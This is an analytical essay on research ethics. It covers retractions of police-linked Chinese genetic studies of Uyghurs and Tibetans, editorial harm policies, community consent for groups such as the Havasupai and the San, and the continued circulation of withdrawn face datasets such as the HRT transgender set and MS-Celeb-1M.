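More than 100 of the papers on Tibetans and Muslim minorities had a co-author from the police, the courts or a related institution. Moreau estimates that about half of all Chinese papers in the field did too. One paper in *Human Genetics* used DNA from nearly 38,000 men, and at least nine of its 30 authors worked for police departments or police academies. Moreau thinks researchers often get authorship in return for collecting samples. If so, police officers probably took some of the blood themselves.

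The largest group of papers appeared in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal that had mainly published medical research. Moreau found 18 there with an automated search. He pointed out that the journal had published only two forensic studies from outside China since its founding in 2013, and suspected that authors had chosen it because they expected it to accept such work.

He complained to the editor-in-chief in March 2021. When months passed without a decision, he wrote to the whole editorial board. Because their positions were honorary, several members did not know that the journal had published the papers. The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021) reported that eight of the 25 members resigned that summer. One of them, the paediatric geneticist Ophir Klein, said the lack of communication had worried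 him.

Joris Veltman, another board member, stayed to press for an investigation. Wiley retracted all 18 papers in February 2024, almost three years after the first complaint, and he then resigned too. In *Ethics in editorship*, a reflection in the *European Journal of Human Genetics*, Veltman (2025) calls this the largest set of retractions ever made over human rights. He writes that the board "could and should have interfered much earlier", that scientists should not collect editorial board seats as status symbols, and that board members should regularly check what their journals publish. He also notes that Wiley never explained who handled the papers' review or why it found nothing wrong.

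*Signs of forced consent*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, counted 30 retractions between 2019 and early 2024 of papers using genetic or biometric data from vulnerable groups in China. Journals have retracted at least two more since. Moreau and his group had complained about over a hundred papers, and at least 70 were still under investigation after more than two years. *PLOS ONE* took only three months to retract a study of blood samples from hundreds of Tibetans, so the delays elsewhere were not inevitable, although investigating 18 papers takes longer than investigating one.

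### Why consent was the complaint that worked

Wiley said it retracted the 18 papers because the consent documents did not match the research. In one, the authors had reported written consent from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa and approval from a university ethics committee, according to Dhundup, a journalist at the Tibetan news site Phayul. Wiley also withdrew the data behind the papers, because the participants had not agreed to public sharing and the data could have identified them.

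Other retractions had similar reasons. In 2020 the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a paper on Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Hui after its corresponding author admitted that no ethics committee had approved the study, despite what the paper claimed. *Human Genetics* retracted the study of 38,000 men over doubts about consent. In June 2024 *Scientific Reports* retracted a study of four populations in Xinjiang by Zhan, Adnan and colleagues. The editors' *Retraction Note* (2024) explains that a police officer may have been on the team collecting blood, which could have made people feel unable to refuse.

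Lack of consent is an attractive ground for publishers to refuse or retract a paper because the authors must prove that they obtained it. Journals already require consent and approval, so an editor can ask for the documents and retract the paper if they are missing or inadequate. Some failures are visible in the paper itself. An *Expression of Concern* (2024) in *Forensic Sciences Research* points out that a paper on five Chinese ethnic groups declared that it involved no human participants, though it described collecting blood from members of these groups. An editor who wanted to retract a paper for expected harm would instead have to show how the police might use it and how much it would help them, and the authors could answer that the same figures help to solve murders.

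A dispute about paperwork also lets a publisher avoid the commercial risk of passing judgement on the Chinese government. In September 2020 the editor of *Annals of Human Genetics*, another Wiley journal, resigned after Wiley declined to publish a letter he had written with Moreau and others. In the letter, they proposed that journals boycott papers from China, and senior managers said that printing it could cause problems for Wiley's office there. Wiley also had other good reasons for caution, since a boycott would have punished many researchers with no connection to the police. Moreau suspected that fear of losing business in China was also delaying decisions at Springer Nature, which owns *Human Genetics*.

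After campaigners pressed the large publishers over the persecution of Uyghurs, Springer Nature asked its editors to take extra care with papers where consent might not have been informed or free, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution*. This rule is sensible, because somebody who can be sent to a camp for refusing has not consented freely, even if they signed a form. If editors applied that reasoning consistently, they would reject almost all police-assisted studies of Uyghurs, and the consent rule would keep out many of the papers that critics want rejected as harmful.

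Editors have not applied it consistently. The publisher MDPI examined seven papers that Moreau had challenged in its journal *Genes* and found no ethical fault. One of them, a study of the origins of the Hui, had several authors who worked for an institute that belongs to China's Ministry of Justice. Dennis McNevin, an Australian co-author of the *Scientific Reports* paper, told *Nature* that police often help with this kind of research, and he disagreed with the later retraction. Police involvement is ordinary in forensic genetics, as he says, but its effect on consent depends on what happens to people who refuse.

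A rule about consent can also be too harsh on authors. In November 2025 *Forensic Sciences Research* retracted a study of Uyghur DNA that researchers in Copenhagen had published five years earlier. The authors had stated that Danish law did not require approval for their work. According to the notice, *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025), the publisher could not establish whether this was true after a long investigation, and it retracted the paper because of the uncertainty. The authors disagreed. The first author was also affiliated with Xinjiang Police College, according to a Guardian report cited in Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend*. That link may explain why people were suspicious of the paper, but the journal did not give it as the reason for the retraction.

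The greater weakness of retracting papers over consent is that consent concerns only the people who gave blood. Moreau called the focus on consent too narrow, and said after the *Human Genetics* retraction that journals should also refuse research "clearly linked to serious harm". A police laboratory with better consent forms could publish the same figures and put the same people at risk, and retractions over consent may even encourage it to improve its forms.

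Retraction can also harm minorities. Pesquisa FAPESP notes that removing data collected without consent leaves ethnic minorities less well represented in genetic databases. A laboratory without reliable figures for Uyghurs may misjudge how strong a DNA match is, which could hurt an innocent Uyghur suspect. That is a reason to collect the data from people who are free to refuse, which probably means working outside Xinjiang for now.

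### Springer Nature's rules on harm to groups

In August 2022 Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, gave its editors explicit power to act on expected harm. Its *Editorial Principles and Guidance* covers groups defined by race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and many other characteristics. Editors may ask for changes to a paper, and in severe cases refuse or retract it, even if an ethics committee has approved the research. The guidance gives four criteria for such content:

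1. It assumes that one human group is inherently superior or inferior to another.
2. It undermines the rights and dignity of a person or group, or "could reasonably be perceived" to do so.
3. It includes text or images that disparage a person or group.
4. It presents a single privileged perspective as if it applied to everyone, and excludes other voices.

Under a separate passage, editors should weigh harm against benefit, and may decline or retract a paper when a substantial risk of harm outweighs any potential benefits. They may also ask outside experts for advice. Advancing knowledge counts as a benefit even if the research has no obvious use. The document opens with a commitment that researchers should be free to pursue and communicate ideas "without fear of repression or censorship", and that they have a duty to avoid preventable harm.

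Other parts of the guidance are requirements of good science. Authors must explain how they sorted people into groups, justify the categories, and say whether they accounted for factors such as income and nutrition. Many stigmatising claims would fail these requirements, so an editor could reject them without having to predict harm.

The four criteria mostly concern what a paper says about a group. The Uyghur face study contained no insults or claims that anyone was inferior, so the first and third criteria would not apply to it. An editor would have to rely on the second, or on the general weighing of harm and benefit, which mentions unintended uses of the results. Under the guidance, authors whose work could undermine people's rights because of their sex, gender identity or sexual orientation should also discuss that risk, and ways to reduce it, in the article itself. This rule would suit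 a classifier that guesses sexual orientation, but the section on race and ethnicity has no equally specific rule.

### Editors as judges of harm

Critics object most strongly to the second criterion, because it covers papers that a reasonable reader might think undermine someone's rights, even if they don't. According to an article in The Conversation, someone could describe almost anything as a right, a harm or an insult to dignity. Governments use research when deciding who should have which rights, so any group with an interest in the decision could demand that a journal correct or retract an unwelcome finding. Editors would decide according to their own values, perhaps under pressure from social media and from a company that answers to shareholders.

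The article's main example is Edward Clarke, a nineteenth-century Harvard professor who claimed that higher education damaged women's fertility. His bestselling book strengthened public opposition to women at universities. But if he had been right, women would surely have wanted to know. The problem was that his science was bad, and feminists at the time attacked it on those grounds. The article concludes that editors should look hard for hidden bias, for example by commissioning reviews from experts with different perspectives, but should not reject a claim because they expect it to cause harm.

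The argument against suppressing research is strong when applied to findings. A journal that suppressed a true but unwelcome finding, such as the higher death rate from heart disease among Black Americans, might hurt the group it wanted to protect.

As with ethics boards, the argument is weaker when the danger comes from a tool. Uyghurs learn nothing useful from a program that labels people by ethnicity. Good science would not make the program safer, since a more accurate classifier could be more dangerous. Even according to the article, academic freedom is not absolute, and a group's rights may sometimes outweigh it.

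In *Ideological Mandates in Publishing*, Urs (2022), then a doctoral student in cognitive science, takes the stricter position that journals should retract papers only for fraud or faulty methods, and that what ought to be true should never decide which evidence scientists get to see. Urs cites Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics for reasons that suited Marxist ideology. The authorities suppressed his opponents, and his policies contributed to famines that killed millions. Urs concedes that Western journals do not imprison anyone, but thinks that well-meaning editors can also distort the scientific record.

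Taken literally, Urs's rule would also have protected the 18 retracted DNA papers, since Wiley withdrew them over consent, not errors in the genetics. Few scientists would accept that result. Journals have long refused to publish sound findings obtained by abusing people, so scientific merit has never been the only condition. However, Urs does not discuss consent, and journals can require it without letting editors predict social consequences.

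The editors of *Nature Human Behaviour*, a Springer Nature journal, defended the guidance in an editorial that Urs quotes. They called the advancement of knowledge "a fundamental public good", but wrote that research can stigmatise people who never took part in it or provide an excuse for undermining their rights. They promised to use the guidance "cautiously and judiciously" and to consult ethics experts and advocacy groups where needed. Stavroula Kousta, the journal's editor, also disagreed that editors should judge science only on its soundness and merit.

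Urs thinks consulting advocacy groups makes matters worse, because they have their own agendas. Supporters of the policy might reconsider it if an editor asked anti-abortion campaigners to vet a study of abortion and well-being. That comparison is a fair objection to giving such groups a veto, but a less convincing one to asking them for facts. People who live under persecution may know how the police find them, which an editor who has never been to Xinjiang probably doesn't.

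Outsiders cannot easily check the editors' promise of caution. Retractions come with a notice, but refused papers leave no public trace, and the guidance does not require journals to report how often they refuse a paper because of expected harm. The *Scientific Reports* retraction of June 2024 concerned the kind of research that Moreau considers harmful. Springer Nature had given its editors power to act on harm almost two years earlier, but they based the retraction on consent. One case cannot show how editors generally use the policy. An annual count of refusals, with a short reason for each, would give critics and supporters more definite evidence to argue about.

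### Responsibility before submission

Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues (2023), in *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science*, defend a wider responsibility but place much of it with researchers. They think scientists should answer for effects they could reasonably foresee, but admit that people will often disagree about what was foreseeable. A single study may shape public beliefs about a group, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to any later harm. They therefore offer their rules as advice for willing scientists, not as a standard for judging individual papers. They also note that competition for jobs rewards researchers who publish quickly and overstate their results, so advice alone is unlikely to change much.

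Zivony and colleagues open with a paper that reported no evidence of bias against Black or Hispanic people in fatal police shootings in the United States. Other scientists criticised the method, and the authors at first rejected the criticism. They later retracted the paper themselves, explaining that people kept using it to support the idea that policing had no racial bias. Zivony and colleagues treat the retraction as an act of social responsibility. Critics of harm-based rules could reasonably see it as a warning, because readers cannot easily tell from that explanation whether the result was wrong or merely unwelcome. If the method could not support the conclusion, a retraction that said so plainly would have served readers better.

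Another of their examples shows how researchers can prevent harm by improving the science. A study of sexual arousal reported that men who called themselves bisexual responded the same way as gay men. The *New York Times* and other outlets then questioned whether male bisexuality existed. Researchers who consulted representatives of the bisexual community later ran a new study and found that the original result came from poor sampling and screening of participants.

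## Who can speak for the community studied?

The researchers who redid the study of bisexual men asked representatives of that community for advice. In other projects, the community shares the decision with the researchers or can veto the work. People call all of these "consultation", so a community can tell little from the word alone about what it will be able to change.

When researchers only consult a community, they still make the decision themselves. The US National Institutes of Health has asked geneticists who study a named population to consider whether and how to consult it, ideally as early as possible. Researchers can follow this guidance without changing anything in response to what they hear.

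The University of Oklahoma shares more control. It formed a centre for the ethics of Indigenous genomic research with three American Indian and Alaska Native research groups. Committees at two of these partners, Southcentral Foundation in Alaska and the Chickasaw Nation, read and approved the centre's literature review, *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research*, before the centre published it.

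According to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*, Taiwanese law requires researchers who study the country's Indigenous peoples, about 2 percent of the population, to get the group's consent both for the research and for publishing the results. A group can therefore agree to a study and still veto publication. When that account appeared in 2017, officials were still debating how a whole group would give its consent.

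### What the Havasupai and the San could demand

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 registered members who live at the base of the Grand Canyon. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected hundreds of blood samples from them to study diabetes, which is very common in the tribe. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as highly taboo subjects in Havasupai culture. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The geneticist in charge said she had permission for wider genetic studies, while tribal members said they had agreed only to the diabetes research.

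The tribe sued, and the parties settled in 2010. The university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 tribe members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) said that the university had apologised and returned the blood, and that they would look for outside money to build a clinic and a high school. Inside Higher Ed reported that university officials still denied wrongdoing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether researchers need a tribe's permission for new uses of its members' samples.

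Removing names from the samples would not have prevented this dispute, because the findings concerned the whole tribe. The tribe could respond as a group because it had elected leaders and a lawyer, and because there was a single university to sue. It also helped that the blood samples were physical objects the university could return.

The San of southern Africa, whom geneticists and anthropologists have studied intensively, tried to set terms for research in advance after their leaders complained that geneticists had bypassed them. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) asks researchers to involve the San from first idea to publication and to submit each project for approval. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, asked researchers to come "through the door, not the window". The code also describes past mistreatment, such as photographs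 of breastfeeding mothers in their homes and a broken promise to show the San a study before it was published.

Under the code, the San may refuse to work again with an institution whose researchers break the rules, and in extreme cases may list the offenders in a "black book". These penalties should worry an anthropologist who hopes to return, but they would have little effect on a computer scientist who downloads an existing set of San genomes or photographs and never needs to meet the San.

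It is also unclear how many San the code represents. The leaders of three groups issued it, and they represent around 8,000 people, according to Akst's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*. About 130,000 San live in five countries, according to The Namibian's *The San people of southern Africa*.

Even among those 8,000, some people reject the council that applies the code. *The limitations of research codes and contracts* (Koot, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who sought the South African San Council's approval in 2019. The council told her that it would have to approve everyone she interviewed and that she could not meet "uneducated" members of the community because they would give her the wrong information. Some residents said they would talk to her only if she had a letter from the council, because they feared punishment. After four weeks without a decision,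 she gave up. On another occasion, a family refused to work with a researcher because of a contract signed by the council. The family said the council did not represent them, and agreed to work with the researcher once they could write their own contract.

Koot and colleagues are mostly ethnographers, who depend on easy access to such communities, but several of them are San. They support the code's aims but object that it treats a divided population as if it had a single voice, and that whoever controls the approval can use it for money or power. They also point out that a community may lose out when a gatekeeper turns researchers away. For example, San groups in Botswana relied heavily on ethnographic research when they won a 2006 court case against their removal from a game reserve, although the government never fully carried out the ruling.

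### CARE and FAIR

Many data archives follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. The principles cover only the condition of a dataset and its description, so a health survey of a small tribe could satisfy all four and still embarrass everyone in the tribe.

The CARE principles for governing Indigenous data are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. The participants compared existing frameworks and concluded that the mainstream ones dealt well enough with data but neglected people and purpose. In its own *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the Global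 Indigenous Data Alliance criticises FAIR for encouraging more sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

Carroll and colleagues want archives to follow both FAIR and CARE. For the tribal health survey, FAIR would require a catalogue entry, standard codes and clear terms of use. CARE would require that the tribe set those terms, judge the possible harms by its own values, and benefit from the results. Some institutions have begun to act on this. In 2019 the Smithsonian Institution, which runs many of the US national museums, adopted a policy of marking digital material as sensitive if exposing it could "threaten the privacy and well-being of a community".

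Carroll and colleagues derive the principle of authority to control from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which recognises Indigenous peoples as political entities with a right to govern themselves. They distinguish Indigenous nations, which hold these rights, from other Indigenous groups and organisations, which have an interest in the data but no sovereignty.

The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* suggests that the principles are relevant beyond Indigenous data. Three of them apply easily to other groups, since any team can aim to benefit the people it studies, take responsibility for its relationship with them and think about harm. Authority to control is much harder to apply. A tribe has a list of members, and leaders whom those members may be able to replace, but gay men in a country that imprisons them have neither, and a list could be used to find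 and arrest them.

Even a tribe loses control over research on its members when they are scattered. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* cites the common practice of recruiting Indigenous people in cities with their individual consent but without asking their tribe. In a small group, one person's genome can reveal much about the others. But a woman who left the reservation twenty years ago may reasonably feel that she alone should decide whether to give a blood sample.

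### Groups without a council

Most minorities at risk from classifiers are more like the city dwellers than the tribe. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for software developers, points out that a community may have no common location, that most people belong to several communities, and that members rarely all want the same thing.

*Negotiating Openness under Authoritarian Risk* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compares two such groups in Hong Kong. Lucas Wong held 13 focus groups with young supporters of the local protest movement in 2020 and 2021. Yumi Wong interviewed asexual and aromantic people, who feel little or no sexual or romantic attraction, and is also an organiser in that community.

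Both see benefits in openness. Full transcripts would let people speak for themselves instead of appearing as a few quotations in an academic's argument. Hongkongers who opposed the protests might come to understand why young people joined them. An archive of asexual people's stories could make a little-known group more visible, which some of its members want.

The two groups face different dangers. The protesters mainly fear the state. Hong Kong's national security law took effect in June 2020, and its Article 43 lets the authorities demand information from people they suspect of holding relevant material. A promise of confidentiality does not override that demand. People who described what they had done at a protest could therefore face legal risks that nobody had foreseen when they took part. Lucas Wong deleted the interviews after publishing his research, so they can no longer be shared.

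Asexual people are more likely to fear their families and acquaintances. A rare combination of pronouns, identity labels and personal details can identify a speaker even in a transcript without names. Some of Yumi Wong's interviewees had survived sexual violence and feared that someone would trace their stories back to them. Identities can also change, so an archive may permanently attach a label to someone who has dropped it.

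Wong and Wong propose that participants be able to veto sharing, edit their own transcripts and set conditions on reuse. A community advisory board would have binding power over archiving and later access. Nobody has tried the whole scheme on either project. Researchers would have to keep a record of who said what to let people revise their transcripts years later. The police would want that record, so deletion was probably safer for the protesters than any form of continuing consent.

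A group without a council can still shape a dataset through the people who help make it. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) name Queer in AI, a research collective, as an example of a community that helps develop datasets and AI models that better reflect marginalised people's experience. Such a collective can bring technical skill and personal knowledge. But its members have chosen to join a visible organisation, so it may know less about the lives of people who are afraid to join one, and it has no mandate to accept risks on their behalf.

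Programs that detect abusive posts usually learn from labels that combine everyone's judgement. *ModelCitizens* shows fairly precisely how the judgements of a group's own members can change those labels. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and LGBTQ people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. For posts about Asians, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

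The researchers then used the members' ratings as the correct answers. By that standard, existing detection tools were right only 63.6 percent of the time on average, and a model trained on the members' ratings outperformed the best of them by 5.5 percentage points. The members therefore changed what counted as an error and how a released program behaves. But they worked through a commercial survey platform, and the researchers chose the groups, the posts and the rating scale. Only three members rated each post, so what was treated as the community's view of a particular post could depend on which members happened to take part.

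### Are groups poor gatekeepers?

The philosopher Eric Juengst objected to group permission long before these projects, in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). Geneticists study populations whose members have mostly had children with one another. Juengst argues that researchers discover the boundaries of such a population only by doing the research, so they cannot ask its permission first. He adds that the population has no moral standing of its own, because nobody belongs to it in the way people belong to a tribe or a congregation.

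Researchers could ask a recognised social group to stand in for the population. Juengst thinks this would be unfair to the group, because its approval cannot protect it from the risks. Suppose a tribe approves a study that finds a genetic link to alcoholism. Employers who read about it may discriminate against the tribe's members, and perhaps also against a neighbouring tribe that nobody asked. Juengst would leave individuals to protect the groups they care about, and would have scientists warn them that those groups may need protection.

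Getting permission is even harder when groups overlap. A gay Uyghur man belongs to at least two groups at risk, and an organisation that speaks for one may ignore or despise the other. Leaders may also fail to represent the people they speak for, a problem raised by the South African San Council's treatment of "uneducated" members.

The bioethicist Charles Weijer defends a limited role for communities. *Protecting Communities in Research* (Weijer 1999) traces the issue to an earlier dispute about whether scientists from rich countries should follow their own ethical standards or local ones when they work in poor countries. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, a later paper he co-wrote, holds that communities have moral worth and that researchers owe them protection. It adds that researchers may need a community's consent if it has a legitimate political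 authority with the power to speak for its members, but that each participant must consent too. *The Ottawa Statement*, which Weijer also helped to write, explains that a gatekeeper cannot consent for individuals because he or she does not know each person's values well enough.

This answers Juengst's objection for the Havasupai, who have such an authority, but it gives no one else a veto. Both documents concern trials that assign whole villages, clinics or classrooms to a treatment. The earlier one says it is unclear how far protections for communities extend to groups that are not really communities.

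Morris Foster, Richard Sharp and colleagues take a different approach, which covers more groups because it requires less. In *The Role of Community Review in Evaluating the Risks* (1999), they argue for community review of genetic studies. Such a review is meant to identify risks to everyone in the group, including people who do not take part in the study, and it need not end in a formal decision. They add that it can help with recruitment and build lasting partnerships.

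Juengst's objections are weaker against review than against a veto, because a veto requires someone who is entitled to decide for everyone else. An adviser who warns a research team that the police search phones at a certain checkpoint only has to know that it happens. Several advisers can all be useful even if they disagree.

With classifiers, the problem of boundaries is smaller, because a program that labels people Muslim uses a category that landlords and rioters already use. But the problem that approval offers no protection is larger. If a Muslim organisation in Delhi had approved Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's name classifier, that would not have protected a tenant in Lucknow whose landlord used it, so a team is mistaken to cite community approval as evidence that its tool is safe.

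### When members disagree or cannot speak freely

Disagreement within a group is normal. *Ask the people* describes workshops that helped develop guidelines for genomic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia. The participants could not agree on whether to expect collective or individual consent, and the organisers did not force a consensus. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* reports that in a Yoruba community in Nigeria, three of four elders and 60 percent of focus group participants thought individuals were free to decide about giving samples, whatever their ruler had approved.

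*Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, a review of such studies, recommends asking the community for consent before asking individuals. Al (2021), in *The value of communities and their consent*, argues that this need not conflict with personal autonomy, because where people ordinarily decide with their leaders' permission, following that custom respects how they make choices. The argument is convincing when members accept the custom, but much less so for the San family who wanted their own contract. Asking in this order lets anyone refuse, but it prevents people from joining a study their leaders have rejected.

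Disagreements within a community are easier to settle over records than over tools. If most members want to share their interviews, the others can withhold theirs, but nobody can opt out of a published classifier. When GLAAD condemned the face study and other gay commentators defended it, no compromise could have given each side what it wanted. A team in this position should probably listen most to those who would suffer most from a mistake. A gay man who is out in San Francisco risks much less than one who is hiding in a country with religious police, so giving their views equal weight makes little sense.

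A hostile government may also claim to speak for the group. Koot and colleagues report that governments in southern Africa appoint some San leaders and refuse to let some San groups have their own traditional authorities. If researchers needed official permission to study Uyghurs, the authorities in Xinjiang would probably approve a police DNA project and forbid a study of the camps. A strict rule of community consent would then help the persecutor in both cases. Weijer's condition that the authority be legitimate prevents this only if someone outside the country is willing to judge whether it is.

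Exiles can speak more freely than people still at home. But they may not know about recent changes there, they have political aims of their own, and the police may punish their relatives. Their accounts are valuable evidence about how a tool might hurt people, but they do not count as permission from the people still living there.

Consulting a community can endanger its members. In 2021 the Hong Kong police asked the group that organised the city's annual Tiananmen vigil for information about its members and activities. Its leaders refused and went to jail. If researchers set up an advisory board of protesters, the police could demand the list of its members. An attendance record from a meeting of closeted gay men would also identify the people who came. Researchers could instead talk to people who are already publicly known as members, or to lawyers and doctors who serve the group, and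 keep no names. If even that is unsafe, they have to decide by themselves, and they should not treat the group's silence as agreement.

### A covenant for Black Americans' data

Black Americans can speak openly and have many organisations, but none that can decide for all of them. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark* (Johnson, Reddick and Smith, 2025) proposes protecting a dataset of Black Americans' values with binding terms called a community data covenant.

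The dataset, CIVIQ, would test how well language models reflect the values and common knowledge of Black people in the United States. The plan, published in December 2025, is to write 4,000 questions about social values and 6,000 about history and culture, and put them to more than 6,000 Black adults. Black editors, historians and educators would help write and check the questions. Johnson and colleagues expect some Black people to object to giving outsiders such broad access to their values and experiences, and they offer the covenant in response to that objection.

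It would forbid several uses of the dataset and of any model derived from it:

- surveillance and predictive policing
- immigration and law enforcement
- insurance and credit scoring
- tenant screening and employment background checks
- any other use to imprison or punish people

The public would see only a ranking of models and a sample of the questions. Anyone wanting the full dataset would have to submit a statement of the intended use, safeguards and benefit to the community, and then sign a data use agreement that includes the covenant's terms.

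The bans are unusually specific, which makes them easier to enforce than a general promise to do no harm, but they leave gaps. The list omits political advertising and disinformation, although a campaign trying to discourage Black people from voting might find data on their values more useful than a landlord would. It is also unclear whether a researcher could use CIVIQ to check a tenant-screening program for racial bias, which is work the covenant ought to encourage.

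A larger weakness is that the plan does not say who would approve users, check on them or punish violations. A university that signs a contract with a user can normally sue if the user breaks it, but Black Americans would not be a party to that contract. The contract could give a named Black organisation the right to enforce it, seats on the committee that approves requests, and a veto over changes to the terms. It could also require users to accept inspections, impose the same terms on anyone who receives a derived model, and delete the data and models after a violation. The organisation would need money for lawyers and technical staff to use these powers.

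The survey would ask about sexual orientation, religion, disability and past imprisonment, and a few of those answers together could single out a respondent. Even a well-funded organisation could not rely on a contract to stop a court order for the records. To keep responses anonymous, Johnson and colleagues would pay people in coins instead of collecting contact details, but respondents would have to show photo identification to redeem the coins. The team would have to keep the identity checks completely separate from the answers.

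## Can a dataset be taken back after release?

A covenant that forbids harmful uses of a dataset cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Several research teams have tried to undo a release by taking the dataset off their website and no longer sharing it, which researchers call withdrawing, retracting or deprecating the dataset. In the best-documented cases, other people kept using the data.

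### The HRT Transgender Dataset

In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, announced a dataset that his team had made from YouTube videos of 38 transgender people. The videos show how people changed over a year or more of hormone replacement therapy (HRT). People often post such videos to help other trans people, who may have few other ways to learn what to expect.

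Ricanek wanted face-recognition programs to recognise the same person before and after treatment. He told The Verge, in *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017), that he was investigating whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border checkpoint. Such research might also help trans travellers when a passport gate fails to match them to an old photograph. But a program that links a woman's face to pictures from before her transition can reveal that she is trans. One woman in the dataset told The Verge that she did not hide her identity, but her inclusion "feels like a violation of privacy". She worried about others, such as trans people in the military who were not out.

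By then the dataset had drawn criticism on Twitter. Ricanek said that he had shared only links to the videos, and had stopped sharing even those three years earlier. He also said that his team had tried to ask people for permission "as a courtesy", though the dataset might have included some who did not reply. He apologised for any pain he had caused.

Keyes and Austin's *Feeling fixes* (2022), an audit by two trans researchers, contradicts most of this account. They used North Carolina's public records law to get about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 and the forms other researchers had filled in to request the data. In April 2021 they found that the dataset's web address still led to a Dropbox folder containing the full videos, with no password required. Deleting a video from YouTube therefore did not remove it from the dataset.

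The emails also show that the team kept sharing data after 2014. In February 2015 a colleague warned Ricanek that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that the team could not share images without permission. Ricanek told her to go ahead. Other researchers received access as late as 2017.

The evidence on consent is less complete, but it supports the same conclusion. Keyes and Austin found no record that the team had contacted anyone in the videos. That alone proves little, because the team collected the videos in 2011 and 2012 and the university had only fragments of email from before 2014. But some people in the dataset had complained that nobody told them, and in 2015 a member of the team wrote to an outside researcher that the team had compiled the videos without written consent.

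The university had decided that the project did not need ethics review. Its own rules require a submission when researchers can identify individuals, even from public data, and Keyes and Austin showed that they could identify people in the dataset. They used links almost ten years old to trace 29 videos and the profiles of the people who posted them. In 17 cases they also found a name, an email address or another social media account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, and none replied.

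Ricanek's team approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, which came from 15 institutions in seven countries. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said that Ricanek had never asked them to delete their copies or told them that the dataset was under scrutiny. Some had passed it on. One had requested it as a doctoral student, then became a professor and gave it to his own students. A Norwegian team used the dataset without requesting it, presumably getting it from a collaborator in India who had requested it. Researchers also printed faces from the dataset in their papers, and those images are still there.

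Press reports disagree about the dataset's size. Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* gives about 10,000 pictures, while the audit and Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* give more than a million. *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation*, the creators' own paper, reports more than 1.2 million. The lower figure may come from the project's website, which listed an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 for 38 people. Many of the dataset's 16 recipients never answered the auditors, so Kayser-Bril's statement that only one of them felt uneasy about the data cannot be confirmed.

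Keyes and Austin conclude that audits as currently imagined are "toothless". Ricanek did not answer their questions, and recipients in other countries had no duty to do so. Keyes and Austin want audit rules to bind everyone who reuses the data and ensure that institutions keep the necessary records. Their experience supports this, because they had these problems even at a public university covered by a records law, which should be one of the easier places to audit. A private company could have refused to hand over the emails.

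### How often people used withdrawn face datasets

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), the largest study of what happens after datasets are withdrawn, examined three datasets, including two that their creators had withdrawn in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million pictures of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC held camera footage of people on Duke University's campus. Critics had reported that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data.

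Peng and colleagues listed the derived datasets, which other researchers had made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the originals, as well as models trained on them. They used a citation database to find papers that cited any of these, and sampled a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset. One of them read the sampled papers to see what data each had used. He read 946 papers, including those for the third dataset, which nobody had withdrawn. The table shows how the sampled papers from 2020 used the two withdrawn datasets.

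| Form used in 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Trained models | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Since the sample was a fifth of the papers, the totals suggest about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. Some researchers may have started before the withdrawal or never heard about it, so the figures do not show how many deliberately ignored it. They also leave out companies that used the data without publishing anything.

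Newer evidence is more limited. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using MS-Celeb-1M on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. Use may have fallen, but the later search relied on the dataset's name, so it could have missed models shared without naming their training data. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that people still frequently redistribute face datasets that are officially unavailable.

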